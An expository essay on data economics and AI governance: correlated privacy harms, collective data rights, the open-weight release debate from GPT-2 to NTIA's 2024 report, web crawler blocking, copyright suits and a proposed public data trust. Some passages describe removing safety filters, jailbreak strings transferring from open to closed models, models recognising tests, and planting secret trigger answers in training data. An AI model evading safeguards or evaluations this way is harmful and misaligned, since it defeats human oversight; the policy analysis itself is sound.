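In Jones and Tonetti's model, consumers sell their data through an intermediary that makes no profit and has no expenses. In the example of the ten hospitals, a scan was worth $16 to the buyer. If it cost $20 to find each patient, explain the sale and record an agreement, nobody would trade, although the whole pool was worth millions. The model also leaves out some ways data can hurt people, such as an insurer refusing to cover anyone with a high risk of illness.

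Cong and colleagues reached a different result by modelling firms that use data for research instead of ordinary production. Monopoly pricing leads these firms to employ too few researchers, and they compensate by using too much data, even when consumers own it. Cong and colleagues would subsidise research and leave the use of data largely alone. Whether an economy shares too little data or too much thus depends partly on whether firms use it for research or for ordinary production.

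The most fundamental criticism of the Jones and Tonetti model concerned its assumption that everyone has the same attitude to privacy and that people who sell their data give up only their own privacy.

### When one person's data reveals another's

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues dropped both assumptions in *Too Much Data* (2022), first released in 2019. Suppose Anna and Ben are relatives, and a company wants to know each one's risk of a disease. Each risk is measured on a scale where it follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between their risks is 0.8.

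If Anna's score is 2, the best guess for Ben is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. That guess will usually be somewhat wrong, and the variance of the error is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Before Anna sold her score, the variance was 1. The company has therefore removed 64 percent of its uncertainty about Ben, who has told it nothing. (In the original model, people sell a noisy signal of the trait. At the same correlation, Anna's signal would remove 32 percent.)

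Now put prices on this. Full knowledge of either person is worth $100 to the company, and partial knowledge is worth a proportionate amount. Anna would mind losing all her privacy as much as losing $50, and Ben as much as losing $175. If the two were unrelated, the company would buy Anna's data and leave Ben alone, which is the efficient result. Because they are related, the following happens instead:

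1. Anna's sale leaves Ben with only 36 percent of his privacy to protect, so he will sell for 0.36 × $175 = $63.
2. Ben's sale does the same to Anna, so she will sell for 0.36 × $50 = $18.
3. The company pays $81 in total and gets information worth $200, for a profit of $119. Buying only Anna's data for $50 would have earned it $114.
4. Anna and Ben have lost privacy worth $225 to them and received $81, so together they are $144 worse off.

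Their loss exceeds the company's gain by $25, so a ban on the sale would have been better. Ben rationally sold for $63 something he valued at $175, because most of it was already gone. As the correlation approaches 1, the prices fall towards zero.

A low price for data therefore does not show that people care little about privacy. VoxEU's *Can we have too much data*, a summary of the argument for general readers, explains that economists had often concluded this from how cheaply people give data away. Jones and Tonetti mention a survey in which most participating students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would hand over the email addresses of three close friends, who had no say in it, for a free pizza.

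VoxEU gives the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data from about 270,000 Facebook users who had installed a personality app, and through them learned about more than 50 million people. Much of this information came directly from the users' connections to their friends, so the case shows one person exposing another more than it shows statistical prediction. The people exposed had not consented to either.

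Sales of correlated data can still be worthwhile overall, as they would be in the example if everyone valued privacy at less than $100. The low prices would then move money from people to the company without reducing the total. Sales become wasteful when people who care strongly about privacy resemble people who don't. Acemoglu and colleagues show that quite small correlations can cause this waste when a whole community sells.

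Competition between platforms does not reliably help. A second platform may attract people who want to get away from users whose data reveals information about them. That raises the price of data, but it also splits users between two smaller services, each less useful than a single large one. A tax on data sales could work if the government set a different rate for each person, but it would need to know how each person's data affected everyone else. A single rate would block beneficial sales as well as harmful ones.

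Acemoglu and colleagues prefer to put a trusted intermediary between people and the platform. The intermediary would alter Anna's data to remove whatever it revealed about Ben, while keeping what it revealed about Anna. In their model, this always does at least as well as both an unregulated market and a ban. But the intermediary needs Ben's data to work out what to remove, so even people who don't want to share their data have to trust the intermediary with it. The method would also defeat the purpose of much medical research, which is to learn from some patients about others who resemble them.

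People can also benefit when a company learns from the records of others like them. In *Data and Incentives*, Liang and Madsen (2020) studied insurers and lenders, who judge customers partly by the records of similar people. If an insurer groups drivers by lifestyle, each driver's own record matters less, so drivers have less reason to take care. If it groups drivers who use the same road, it can tell that a bad stretch of road caused some of the accidents. Each driver's record then becomes a better guide to skill, which gives drivers more reason to take care. Liang and Madsen also found that when firms compete freely on terms, sharing customer data across the industry makes consumers better off with either kind of grouping. A rule that treated every inference about a third party as a harm would prevent some useful inferences.

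### Viljoen's case for deciding together

In work that began to circulate in 2020, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen drew a political conclusion from the fact that data about one person applies to others. Viljoen distinguished a person's relation to the company that collects the data from the relations among people whom the data groups together. Proposals to pay people for data or to strengthen individual consent deal only with the relation between the person and the company. Yet companies value data largely because it shows "the ways that people are like one another", a phrase of Viljoen's that Solove quotes.

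On this view, Anna cannot give valid permission for what the company will do to Ben, and paying her more does not help him. But Ben should not necessarily have a veto either. If a health service wants the records to find out why a disease runs in families, the benefit to thousands of other people may justify using them over the objections of a few. Viljoen concluded that the people affected should decide together, through democratic institutions, which purposes justify collecting data. Viljoen goes further than Acemoglu and colleagues, who add up gains and losses in money, by asking who has the standing to make the decision.

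A defender of private ownership could answer that owners can bargain collectively. A union acting for both Anna and Ben would refuse to sell their records, because selling both costs its members $225 and is worth only $200 to the company, so no price could satisfy both sides. But the company could offer Anna slightly more than $50, and if she left the union to accept, the company would still learn 64 percent of what it wanted to know about Ben. To prevent this, the union would need the power to hold its members to a joint decision, and it still couldn't protect people who never joined. A union with that power resembles the data trusts and cooperatives described earlier, with ownership as the legal starting point.

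Solove accepts that one person's data can reveal information about others, but he rejects both individual and collective ownership and would instead regulate what companies do. For example, a law could forbid insurers to raise anyone's premium because of a predicted disease. This would protect Ben whether or not Anna sold her data, and neither would have to negotiate. Regulation seems a better remedy than property for harms that lawmakers can identify in advance. It helps less in deciding whether, and on what terms, the hospital group should let a company train a model on its records when the use is lawful and the patients disagree about whether it is worthwhile.

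Group decisions have problems of their own. Suppose a company offers 100 patients $90 each for their records, which it values at $100 each. If 55 patients value their privacy at $50 and 45 value it at $175, the sale wins by 55 votes to 45. The majority gains $2,200 in total and the company gains $1,000, but the minority loses $3,825. The majority can sell the minority's privacy just as Anna could sell Ben's, which is the problem voting was supposed to solve. Letting the 45 withdraw their records would not fully protect them if the other 55 records revealed much of the same information. Requiring unanimity would protect them, but it would recreate the anticommons by giving every patient a veto.

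## How the argument over releasing model weights began, 2019 to 2024

Publishing a model's weights, like selling a medical record, can affect people who had no say in the decision. AI researchers nevertheless had a strong custom of publishing their work. The argument over weights began in February 2019, when OpenAI departed from that custom.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI trained a language model called GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and it could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company announced that it would withhold the trained model because of concerns about malicious use. It published a much smaller version and called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

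OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news stories, so it withheld the training data and the weights of the larger versions. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

MIT Technology Review reported that by May OpenAI was calling its policy a "staged release". The full model had about 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI first released a version with 124 million, then one about a quarter of the full size, then one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Selected research institutions studied the full model before its public release. In August OpenAI said that their findings, or misuse of the 774-million version, could still change its plans.

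*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during those nine months. This doesn't settle whether the caution was necessary. GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest criminals, the delay may have helped, or OpenAI may have missed some misuse, since it could not see what people did with downloaded weights.

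The delay was also easy to get around. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious actor could do the same (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*). Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were dangerous but said this was a reason for openness, because researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse.

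### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Socher's argument came from computer security. People who discover a flaw in software usually warn its maker, give the maker time to fix it and then publish the details. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the same practice would make AI safer. They thought the answer depended on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and could use it, and on whether defenders could find a good remedy and spread it easily.

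Suppose 100 criminals want to exploit a software flaw, and 80 of them would find it without help. If nobody publishes the flaw, 80 attacks succeed. If someone does, all 100 criminals know about it, but an automatic update repairs 95 percent of computers, so only 5 attacks succeed. Now suppose 100 fraudsters want to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and only 10 could build the software themselves. If someone publishes the software, all 100 have it, and if just 20 percent of companies change how they approve payments, successful frauds rise from 10 to 80.

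Criminals had already carried out a voice fraud of this kind. It worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that is hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe compared such weaknesses to a flaw in door locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

Software that detects AI-generated material is at best a partial remedy. A University of Washington team built Grover, a generator of fake news, partly to help develop detectors. The team found that Grover's articles were harder to catch if an attacker first ran them through a detector and kept only the ones that passed, unless the detector had trained on many similar examples. Detecting fake voices would also require monitoring people's phone calls.

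Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use what is published but could not have made it themselves. For weights, this includes anyone who can run a model but can't afford to train one. Developers often reply that a rival will soon publish something similar anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe thought developers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

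They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that could be misused would make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, which might still justify it.

### Licences, filters and leaks

In 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration, published BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, and tried to limit its use by contract. The licence, which *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces, also covers models that other people derive from BLOOM. According to *BLOOM* (2022), anyone may use the model free of charge if they obey 13 restrictions on harmful uses. The source code has an ordinary open-source licence without these restrictions.

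A licence like this may influence a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues pointed out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that breaches are hard to trace once anyone can download a model, and that someone planning serious harm will not worry about breaking a licence.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that developers adopted such licences quickly at first, especially for large models. But the licences remained a minority. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found them on 12.1 percent of models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, and open-source licences on 61.5 percent. Well-known models from Mistral, IBM, Alibaba and Microsoft had no such restrictions.

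Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a service. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman. The company then published the weights in August 2022, with a filter against sexual images that users could remove by deleting one line of code. Pornography made with versions of the model soon spread online, including images of real people who had not consented, whereas the misuse feared with GPT-2 had not appeared.

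In early 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of a language model called LLaMA and approved applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that copies were soon available through torrents, which let people pass files directly from one computer to another. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive to express concern.

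Vetting becomes less reliable as the number of recipients grows. If 500 researchers each have a 99.5 percent chance of keeping a file safe, the chance that none of them leaks it is about 8 percent. Even after the leak, Meta widened access in July 2023 by letting almost anyone download Llama 2, although the licence excluded commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

### The case for holding some models back

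Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had done more good than harm so far, but they worried that future models might help people build biological weapons or attack power grids. They advised developers to assume that the next generation could be that capable, and not to publish such models at first.

By one estimate, the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but anyone could run it on rented chips for about $4 an hour. An attacker might not need many hours, because finding a single critical flaw could be enough to disrupt a power grid.

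They also doubted that people would install safety updates. Users of ordinary software want security updates because a flaw can harm them, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version. Publishing one model's weights can also make other models less safe. Researchers used the weights of open models to find strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

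Much of the paper is about ways to get the benefits of openness without publishing weights. The main proposals, and their weaknesses, are as follows:

| Aim | Alternative to publishing weights | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks for flaws | Independent auditors; rewards for people who report problems | A developer may choose a friendly auditor; a reward trial by OpenAI drew over 1,500 entries but few new discoveries |
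| Safety research | A special service that allows fine-tuning and closer study; downloads for vetted researchers | The developer decides who may study what; downloaded copies can leak |
| New applications | Add-ons that connect a closed model to other software | Outside companies cannot test or adapt the model as fully |
| Wider control over AI | Public deliberation, democratically chosen boards, regulation | Companies may gain too much influence over their regulators |

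On control, Seger and colleagues added that the decision to publish is itself one that private companies probably should not make alone.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues thought this debate lacked a proper comparison. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little danger if Wikipedia explains it equally well. They proposed measuring marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond the harm people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. The 25 authors included employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, all of which had an interest in open models.

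Their method has six steps. The table shows how they applied it to sexual images that people make of someone without consent.

| Step | Application to sexual images |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
| Assess the existing risk | Photoshop had long made this possible; an older type of AI behind a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 images of women |
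| Assess existing defences | Social media platforms can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates removals across platforms |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use it easily; several real cases had caused clear harm |
| Consider new defences | Some models run on a phone, so withdrawing them is not feasible; websites can remove versions made for this purpose, and legislators can punish offenders |
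| State uncertainties and assumptions | Better safeguards on future models would not affect those already released; offenders may move to encrypted services |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable in that case, but low for software that searches for security flaws. Hackers had used such tools for years, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. Defenders could use the models too. When Kapoor and colleagues gave the same faulty code to ChatGPT and Llama 2, both found the flaw, and a company monitoring ChatGPT could not easily tell whether the person asking meant to repair the code or attack it.

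The contrast between the two cases supports Shevlane and Dafoe's view that the balance between attack and defence varies. The low rating for security flaws applied to the models of early 2024. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in the models would not greatly change the balance.

Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Seger and colleagues, for example, had given no evidence that open models had contributed to cyberattacks and had not compared them with closed models or internet searches. This was fair, but Seger and colleagues were mainly concerned with future models, for which no such evidence could exist. The two groups disagreed largely over who should have to prove their case before a release.

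The result also depends on what a new model is compared with. Suppose each new open model makes a certain attack 10 percent more likely to succeed than the previous one did. Each release adds little, but after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field is useful here because it concerns the total increase. Kapoor and colleagues said that their method was not a complete guide to release decisions, since it did not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

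### The US government's advice in July 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, conducted it and received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

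NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk, comparing the risk from releasing a model's weights with the risk from closed models, other technology (including smaller AI models), and open models that people could already download. It added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

NTIA said that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did. It noted that an attacker would also need materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill. So by mid-2024 the extreme danger that Seger and colleagues had warned about had not appeared, although NTIA thought future models might bring it. The evidence on cyberattacks was unclear, but NTIA thought the largest added risk in the near term might come from phishing and other ways of tricking people.

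The order limited the study to models with at least tens of billions of weights, and NTIA set the lower limit at 10 billion. People were already using much smaller models to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, so a restriction based on size would have missed one of the best-documented harms. NTIA warned that restrictions could slow safety research and drive talent abroad, and would not stop other countries from publishing weights.

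NTIA treated the abilities of the best closed models as the most important warning sign, because open models tend to acquire similar abilities within months or years. It therefore wanted the government to track this lag. If testers found that a closed model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the lag was nine months, the government would have roughly nine months to prepare. NTIA recommended that the government develop risk indicators and thresholds for action, and it listed restrictions on access among the possible responses.

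NTIA recognised a serious weakness in this plan. Most research examined models that developers had already released, so researchers might prove a danger only after the weights were public. Testing closed models first reduces this problem if the tests are reliable and open models do not catch up too quickly.

Later experience made the plan look harder to carry out. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives, and leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It also says that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with stronger reasoning, made misuse more practical wherever users could get past its safeguards. Fine-tuning after release could weaken those safeguards further, so a comparison on the day of release does not show how much harm a model will do. The *Framework*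 recommends the most intensive testing for any open model that surpasses the best closed ones.

### Arguments for and against release

The economic argument for release is that it saves other companies the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues put that cost at about $6 million for the Llama 2 models, at early 2024 prices for rented chips. Opponents reply that release promotes competition among companies that build applications, but much less among those that train the leading models, because training those models still takes enormous computing power. The original developer can also use outsiders' improvements in its own products.

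Researchers need weights to study how a model works internally. They also need old models to remain available, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed model that its developer has retired. A developer could meet some of these needs through a special research service, but only for people it approves. Even with the weights, researchers can't trace a model's bias to its source without the training data.

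Privacy is another reason to publish model weights. A closed provider could promise not to keep the hospital group's notes, but the hospitals might have trouble checking. Open weights also mean that no supplier can withdraw the model or change which questions it answers. The hospitals would still need chips to run the model, and few companies supply them. NTIA also warned that a very popular open model could become a single point of failure. If every hospital used the same model, its mistakes would affect them all.

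The main argument against releasing weights is that nobody can recall them afterwards. Supporters of openness answer that restricted models leak too, as LLaMA did. That is a good objection to giving out copies, even to vetted researchers, but a weaker one to keeping the weights on the developer's own servers, where far fewer people can copy them.

Opponents also object that developers cannot monitor what people do with downloaded weights. When a developer hosts a model, it can close the account of someone who repeatedly asks for help with a weapon. Monitoring is less useful when harmful and legitimate requests look alike, as they do in the search for software flaws. Some monitoring might still be possible after the release of a very large model, because most people have to run such models in commercial data centres, whose owners could cooperate with the developer.

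Users can also remove the safeguards from an open model. Supporters of open models reply that people get around the safeguards on closed models too, through clever prompts or fine-tuning services. NTIA accepted this but argued that the developer of a closed model can inspect the data customers send for fine-tuning and add examples that reinforce safe behaviour, and that neither method works reliably once users have the weights.

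## Public web data after ChatGPT: closure, licensing and pooling, 2023 to 2026

Developers had built their language models largely from public web pages, usually without asking the people who wrote or owned them. Those people began to object while researchers were arguing over who should be able to download the models.

Website owners had long tolerated crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, because search engines sent visitors in return. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has published an archive of such copies since 2008. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that filtered versions of this archive supplied over 80 percent of the training text for Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-3.

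ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, showed that text copied from websites could be used to replace visits to them. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a line of code may never see the forum where volunteers worked out the answer, so the forum loses advertising income and perhaps a future volunteer. Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) point out in *Market Design for AI* that traffic to Stack Overflow, a large programming forum, fell significantly after chatbots arrived. Hess and Ostrom had worried that a knowledge commons might receive too few contributions. Copying can contribute to this problem by weakening people's reasons for writing new pages, even though it leaves existing pages intact.

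### The web closes to crawlers

Most site owners who object to crawlers use a text file called robots.txt to name the crawlers and the pages each should avoid. In August 2023 OpenAI published the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, with instructions for blocking it. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reports that almost 125,000 sites had rules for GPTBot that month and 578,000 had them by November.

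*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how much training text came from websites that had closed themselves to crawlers. It used an internet archive to track the instructions that 14,000 web domains, all sources for three widely used training datasets, gave to crawlers up to April 2024. The share of text in the datasets from sites that completely shut out at least one major AI or archiving crawler rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent in April 2024. Among the nearly 4,000 largest sources, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in the year to April 2024, and for news sites in that group it reached almost 45 percent.

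A site counted as restricted even if it blocked only one company, and many blocked some companies but overlooked others. Among the largest sources in one dataset, sites with 26 percent of the text restricted OpenAI's crawlers, while sites with 4 percent restricted Meta's. Some owners blocked crawler names that Anthropic said did not belong to it but omitted the name of its real crawler.

Four later counts cover different parts of the web. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited sites and a separate list of news outlets. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) followed reputable news sites over time. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) covered leading British and American news sites. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) sampled young software and finance companies.

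| Date | Sites | Share that block |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Reputable news sites | Nearly 60% block at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023 |
| August–September 2025 | The million most visited sites | 10.6% block GPTBot |
| August–September 2025 | The thousand most visited sites | 25.2% block GPTBot |
| September 2025 | 3,668 news outlets | 34.2% block GPTBot |
| January 2026 | Almost 100 top UK and US news sites | 79% block at least one training crawler |
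| October 2026 | 569 start-ups | 3.2% block at least one training crawler |

The figures for "at least one" crawler are naturally higher than those for GPTBot alone. Most of the remaining variation reflects what a site is for. A newspaper sells what it writes, whereas a start-up publishes web pages so that people will find it. Only three of the 569 start-ups blocked any of the crawlers that AI search services use. (Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers.)

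Selective blocking could change what models learn. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55 percent of outlets rated high for factual accuracy blocked GPTBot, compared with under 4 percent of those rated low. In FineWeb, a public dataset made from Common Crawl, the share of text from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46 percent in the first release they examined, from 2020, to 0.26 percent in the 2025 release. Blocking may not explain the whole drop, since much of it could have happened before GPTBot existed. They also found that the educational quality of the text improved slightly.

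The numbers overstate the closure, because robots.txt is a request that a crawler can ignore. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite research from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Even a company that obeys robots.txt may use one crawler for training and another to fetch pages for users, and a page fetched for a user can end up in a chat that the company later trains on. New rules also don't affect existing copies. More than 20 percent of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb's educational subset came from sites that have since closed those pages to Common Crawl, and anyone can still download that text.

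Non-profits and researchers have lost access along with AI companies. Search Engine Journal reported that 75 percent of leading news sites blocked the crawler of the non-profit Common Crawl, more than any other training crawler, while 62 percent blocked GPTBot and 46 percent blocked Google's. Publishers block Common Crawl because AI companies download its archive, but over 10,000 research articles have reportedly cited it. Longpre and colleagues would prefer a system that lets site owners specify permitted uses, such as search or non-commercial research, instead of trying to list every company.

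### Licences and lawsuits

Publishers that can block AI companies from their content can also charge them for access. The Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers* notes that the German publisher Axel Springer was among the first to strike a deal with OpenAI. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *The Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and others allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of its competitors. They attribute this difference to licensing agreements.

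The known prices are large for companies with large collections. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's 2024 agreement with the newspaper's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Reuters reported the same year that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. Reddit's users wrote the posts but received no share of the fee and had no vote on the deal. By contrast, the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book in 2024, half of the total fee for a three-year AI licence, and let them refuse.

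How much developers need to pay depends on copyright law. In the United States, the main question is whether training counts as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Farboodi and colleagues describe two rulings from 2025 that are hard to reconcile. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that fair use covered books Anthropic had bought but not books it had downloaded from pirate websites. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge in the same district accepted Meta's use of pirated books to train Llama, but stressed that the authors suing Meta might have won with better evidence. Neither ruling settles what a developer with a different dataset may do.

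In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the *Bartz* case, or about $3,000 before legal fees for each of some 480,000 books. To qualify, a book had to be among the pirated copies and have a standard book number and a timely US copyright registration. Authors share the money with their publishers. The settlement left out unregistered books, including many by foreign authors, as well as books that Anthropic had bought and everything people had written on websites. It also gave Anthropic no licence for future training. The $3,000 therefore reflects the legal risk of using pirated copies and is a poor guide to a book's value as training data.

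Under a 2019 European Union directive, companies may mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right, and for online text the reservation has to be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training data. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, refers to thirteen recommended techniques for expressing a reservation. Britain's exception for text mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a system closer to the EU's, which writers and musicians strongly opposed.

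European courts have also reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London held, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store Getty's photographs. A week later, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics that they could reproduce. Both were first-instance rulings. The question matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer whose weights contain copies would be distributing those copies to everyone who downloads the model.

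Licensing and litigation have paid some owners well and given publishers real power to refuse the use of their work, but have done little for people who posted on someone else's website. Exclusive or expensive licences also favour the richest developers, so a university that wants to publish an open model may have to train it without the best recent journalism.

### Would stronger rights be enough?

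Suppose courts required permission for all training, and developers could negotiate with every writer at no cost. Economists had already argued that related people undercut each other when they sell personal data. Farboodi and colleagues apply a similar idea to creative work in a January 2026 draft paper.

Their model has one AI developer and *N* creators. Each creator chooses a level of quality, *k*, and the cost of producing it rises with its square. The developer offers a price for each unit of quality, buys all the work and combines it. If the creators make similar mistakes, combining their work removes fewer of them. With ρ as the correlation between any two creators' errors, the quality of the developer's model is:

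*K* = *N* × *k* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

Take ten creators, each of whom spends *k*²/2 to produce quality *k*. A creator who is offered a price *p* does best by choosing *k* = *p*. The results for two levels of correlation are:

| | Unrelated work (ρ = 0) | Overlapping work (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Price the developer offers | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Quality each creator supplies | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Quality that would be best for everyone together | 1.00 | 0.18 |

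The paper's main result is that creators supply half the ideal quality in both columns. Strong property rights leave creators with too little incentive even when bargaining is free, though such rights should encourage people to create. Under free use the price is zero, so in this model nobody creates anything.

In these equations, the developer's power as the only buyer causes the shortfall by itself, although Farboodi and colleagues also attribute it to the overlap between creators. The shortfall is the same with no overlap, because overlap lowers the price and the ideal effort by the same proportion. A sole buyer that raises its price to get slightly better work has to pay the higher price for all the work, so it stops raising the price too soon. The figure of one half also depends on how costs are assumed to rise with quality. If they rose with the cube of quality, creators would supply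 about 58 percent of the ideal.

The result is a stronger argument against a single dominant buyer than against property rights, because several developers competing for the same work would have to offer more. Even with one buyer, property rights in the example produce 75 percent of the greatest possible net benefit, much more than free use does. However, the developer keeps twice as much of that benefit as the ten creators combined.

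The prediction for free use is also too pessimistic, because creators in the model have no other customers. Real journalists have subscribers, and Wikipedia volunteers write without pay. Farboodi and colleagues plan to let creators sell directly to the public in a later version of the model.

In a second version of the model, some creators are original and others are conventional, meaning that they follow a common style or share a common bias. Original creators again supply about half the ideal quality, while conventional ones supply at least roughly 79 percent of it. Farboodi and colleagues suspect, but have not yet proved, that original creators would eventually give up, leaving developers to train on conventional work and the output of older models until quality declined.

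The draft's proposed remedy is an intermediary that bargains for creators as a group, as collecting societies do for songwriters. It would charge developers a high fixed fee for access but little for each additional piece of text, and would use part of the revenue to reward originality. But conventional creators would probably be the majority and could vote to abolish the reward. The intermediary would also have to measure originality, which the draft assumes it can do.

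### A public trust for training data

A government could create a much larger bargaining body. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, proposed a national data trust that would control access to training data on behalf of the public. Delacroix and Lawrence had imagined many trusts competing for members, whereas this one would act for everybody in the country. It would work as follows:

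1. Collect: The trust copies public web pages, within copyright and privacy law, and documents what it has. It invites artists and others whose work it may not copy to opt in. Companies such as Google and Meta hand over user data, either at each user's request or because the government orders it.
2. License: Commercial developers apply for the data. The trust can set conditions, such as outside audits or limits on how the public reaches the finished model.
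3. Take a share: Developers pay a percentage of their revenue into public funds. A fund for artists, for instance, could award grants, much as Canada shares out a levy on blank recording media.
4. Check: The trust verifies that developers have trained only on its data.
5. Keep developers from going elsewhere: A law could require the trust's approval for any commercial model trained on web data. A voluntary alternative is a label like the one for Fair Trade coffee.

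Public funds make more sense here than individual payments. If a developer earned $10 billion a year and paid a 2 percent royalty, the trust would receive $200 million a year. That would give 250 million adults 80 cents each, or 4,000 artists and writers $50,000 each.

The fourth step is the hardest. Chan and colleagues suggest adding secret question-and-answer pairs to the data, so that a model trained on it will give the secret answers. Altering as little as 0.01 percent of an image dataset can plant such a response. These answers would show that a developer used the trust's data, but not that it used no other data.

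To test whether the model was trained on other data, the developer would save copies of the weights throughout training, and the trust would repeat some of the steps between them and compare the results. Repeating every step would take as much computation as training the model. If the developer cheated in 10 of 1,000 steps and the trust repeated 50 at random, the trust would have about a 40 percent chance of catching any of the ten. Choosing the steps that changed the weights most may improve the odds, but Chan and colleagues knew of no method with a formal guarantee. A developer could also pass the test and then train the model further in secret. A company that rents out chips could compare the finished weights with those the trust had approved, but this would not help if the developer owned its chips.

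Chan and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the trust. Companies or politicians might capture its board. Models may increasingly learn from text written by other models, which would reduce the trust's bargaining power. The trust would also have difficulty tracking small teams and open-source developers, but Chan and colleagues gave this a low priority because they expected open models to remain behind the best private ones. An open-weight developer may have no revenue to share, and people who download its model can train it further on anything they like.

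The trust is still a proposal and has not supplied any data or paid anyone. In theory, it would give the public more influence than licensing does, but only through a board that reports to the legislature. If the government made participation compulsory, a novelist who disliked the trust's terms might have no way to leave.

### Repairing the digital commons

*Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) focuses more on the condition of the web than on who owns existing text. Its "digital commons" includes Wikipedia, public software, Reddit and news sites. In Ostrom's terms, much of this is open access on privately owned websites, because contributors do not make the rules.

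They feared that AI would damage it in two ways. First, AI can produce text faster than people can check it, often with subtle errors, and later models may then learn from those errors. This had already happened on a small scale with Wikipedia, where bots wrote most of the articles in Swedish and in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and researchers trained models on them, believing that people had written them. Second, AI gives people reasons to stop contributing or to move their work to sites that crawlers cannot reach. The increase in blocking since 2023 is consistent with the second prediction.

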